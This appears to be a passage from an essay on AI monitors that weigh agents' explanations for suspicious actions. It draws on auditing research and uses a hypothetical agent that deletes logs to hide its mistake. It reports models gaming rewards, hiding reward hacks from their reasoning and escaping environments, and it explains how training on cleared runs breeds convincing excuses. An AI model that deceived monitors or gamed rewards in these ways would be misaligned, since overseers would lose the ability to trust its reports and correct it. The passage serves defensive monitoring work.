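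In *Belief perseverance in audit analytical review*, Koonce (1990) had auditors consider an innocent explanation for an unusual profit margin. Those who wrote out why it might be right came to believe it more, and those who wrote out why it might be wrong came to believe it less. When auditors did both, the second task seemed to have more influence. A reviewer's form should therefore ask for the case against the explanation last. This order effect needs replication, though, because Koonce had predicted the opposite.

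More paperwork can also make reviews worse. *The Use of Audit Working Paper Review* (Ballou, 1996) measured the risk that senior reviewers, who check other auditors' work, would accept an innocent explanation when the accounts were wrong. An aid designed to help them recall relevant knowledge reduced the risk, but an instruction to write review notes increased it. Ballou suggests that writing the notes used up attention the reviewers needed to think about other causes. Koonce set a narrower task, which was only to give reasons why one explanation might be wrong. A form for reviewing agents should probably ask only for such reasons, not for general comments.

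An operator should also consider who appears to be giving the explanation. Anderson, Moreno and Mueller (2003), in *The Effect of Client vs. Decision Aid as a Source of Explanations*, gave auditors insufficient explanations for an unusual figure. The auditors rated them as more sufficient when they came from a decision aid than from the client. An AI monitor's summary that read "logs deleted because the disk was full" could have the same effect on a human reviewer, because the reason would seem to come from the monitor. The summary should attribute the reason to the agent and state whether anybody has checked it.

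### False alarms, intentions and honest mistakes

A monitor could avoid most of this trouble by never reading explanations, as Claude Code's monitor does. But it would then miss admissions like the internal research model's, and it would have a harder time clearing innocent agents. A monitor that saw only the deletion could still check for a full disk, but a deletion on a server has many possible innocent causes, and the agent's explanation identifies which one to check first. Without any check, a monitor with a 5% threshold would block all 922 innocent agents in the example.

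Reviewers have little time for these checks, but most of the work can be automated if operators prepare for it. For instance, a server could send its disk readings to another machine every minute, and the operator could require agents to name the reading they relied on before deleting anything. The best cases to check by hand are those where a mistake would do serious harm and the explanation lowered the score a lot. A few random checks are also useful because they show how often this system's explanations are false when nobody had a reason to doubt them.

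Some claims concern only intent, such as an agent's claim that it deleted files to keep the website running, and no record can directly confirm them. But an agent with that aim would probably have chosen files that freed a lot of space, stopped once there was enough, and told the owner what it had removed. Deleting only the log from the hour of its own mistake would fit that aim badly. A replay can test the aim more directly but takes more resources. If neither approach provides evidence, the monitor should keep its suspicion score close to the original. An innocent agent whose only defence is its good intentions may then remain under suspicion, which is one reason to make blocks reversible and minimally disruptive.

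Another objection is that a true excuse can accompany misconduct. In the example, the monitor releases 11 guilty agents whose disks really were full, and they account for $20,900 of the remaining $21,100 in costs. A second check, such as whether the deleted logs recorded the agent's earlier mistake, might catch them, but a more careful check of the disk would not. A second check that made no errors would be worth up to about $22 for each of the 931 confirmed cases.

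A refuted claim may also be an honest mistake. If nearly all innocent agents in this position would make the same mistake, suspicion after a refutation is about 67% rather than 97%. The agent should stay blocked, because 67% is still far above the threshold, but that figure is a poor basis for a final judgement. The investigator should look for the source of the mistake. For example, if the agent read another disk's usage figure just before the deletion, the transcript will probably show it.

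The investigator should check "it was a mistake" as carefully as the original excuse. In *Explaining Away Intentional Misstatements*, Hamilton, Smith and Carlisle (2024) studied what happens when an auditor has found a misstatement and asks how it arose. In their two experiments, managers used excuses that made fraud look unintentional, especially when they had left information out. These excuses made auditors less sceptical, particularly about omissions. An agent whose first excuse fails can offer another, and a guilty agent has good reason to say "I misread the disk" rather than admit what it did.

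### When reassuring explanations earn rewards

The procedure depends on how often guilty agents give reassuring explanations, and training can change that. Suppose a developer trains each new version of a model only on runs that a monitor has cleared. At first, 30% of guilty runs contain a reassuring explanation. The monitor clears 90% of guilty runs that contain one and 40% of those that don't. Training on the cleared runs then multiplies the odds that a guilty run contains a reassuring explanation by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. If every round of training has the same effect, the share rises from 30% to 49%, then 68%, 83% and 92%.

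Suppose also that innocent agents always give a reassuring explanation and that suspicion starts at 10%. Such an explanation should lower suspicion to 3.2% before the training, but only to 9.2% after four rounds of it. A monitor that still used the old rates would lower suspicion to 3.2%, and the model would appear to have become safer.

The rates are invented, but developers have seen models pick up such habits. In February 2026, during the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic thinks the habit spread from tasks that did mention one. The model also kept gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive caveats. Anthropic went back to a version of the model from three days earlier, before it had learned this, and changed the training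 tasks. An admission of uncertainty is normally a mildly good sign, but it stops being one when a model has been rewarded for adding it to everything.

An experiment in *Gaming the Judge* shows how large the reward for a better account could be. *Gaming the Judge* gave two web agents, both built on GPT-5-mini, different instructions for writing their reasoning. The agents completed nearly the same share of 50 tasks, but the judges, GLM-4.1V and GPT-4o, overestimated one agent's success rate by 19.6 and 22.9 points respectively. If these verdicts had been the reward, training would have favoured that agent's way of writing even though it did no better work. The experiment did not train the agents on the verdicts, so it does not show how quickly a model would learn from them.

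Checking claims removes some of this incentive, because an unsupported excuse no longer gets an agent cleared. The agent still has an incentive to wait and misbehave when a true excuse is available, such as when the disk is full. Checking also rewards an agent for finding records that the monitor wrongly believes the agent can't reach.

### Keeping verdicts out of training

Developers can weaken the link between a monitor's verdicts and what a model learns, but every way of doing so costs something.

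| Option | Main cost |
|---|---|
| Use verdicts to investigate, never as a reward or penalty | The developer gives up a direct way to discourage misconduct |
| Reward only actions and results, and hide reasoning and explanations from the scorer | The scorer loses admissions and useful context |
| Stop a bad run without scoring it | The developer loses the run, and the remaining runs still favour misconduct that the monitor missed |
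| Use flags to find and repair training tasks that invite cheating | Repairs take staff time and can delay training |
| Keep one monitor out of every training decision | The developer has to build and maintain a second monitor that it cannot use to improve the model |

Penalizing flagged actions may teach a model to misbehave less as well as to explain itself more convincingly. A developer that takes the first option and never penalizes them gives up the improvement in behavior to avoid the more convincing explanations. Which effect is larger probably depends on the evidence the monitor uses. If the monitor relies on the disk record, the model's easiest way to avoid a penalty may be to leave the logs alone, but if it relies on the model's account, a more convincing account is enough. In Google's training run, the penalty that was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning mostly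 taught the model to stop mentioning its reward hacks.

Hiding the reasoning from the scorer is simple in principle but hard to guarantee in a large training system. Anthropic tries to avoid training on the chain of thought, but found that a fraction of its runs had done so by accident, and traced this to several misconfigurations. In April 2026 it froze all changes to its production training tasks for about a month to rebuild the system. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems such as cheating, broken instructions and misconfiguration, and put them back only after fixing them.

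Stopping bad runs is not entirely neutral, because if the developer discards every run the monitor flags and trains on the rest, the only misconduct left in the data is what the monitor missed. This is the same selection as in the example with the 2.25 factor. After the hacking incidents, Anthropic paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks and built a classifier to watch for agents breaking out of their environments. It modified the classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk tasks were still waiting for a manual review or a newer classifier.

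A separate monitor that never influences training can show whether the main one is becoming less useful. If the main monitor flags fewer actions while the separate monitor still finds as much misconduct, the model has probably learned to avoid being flagged by the main one. The developer must not use the separate monitor to choose between versions of a model, because releasing whichever version it flags least selects for models that avoid being flagged by both.
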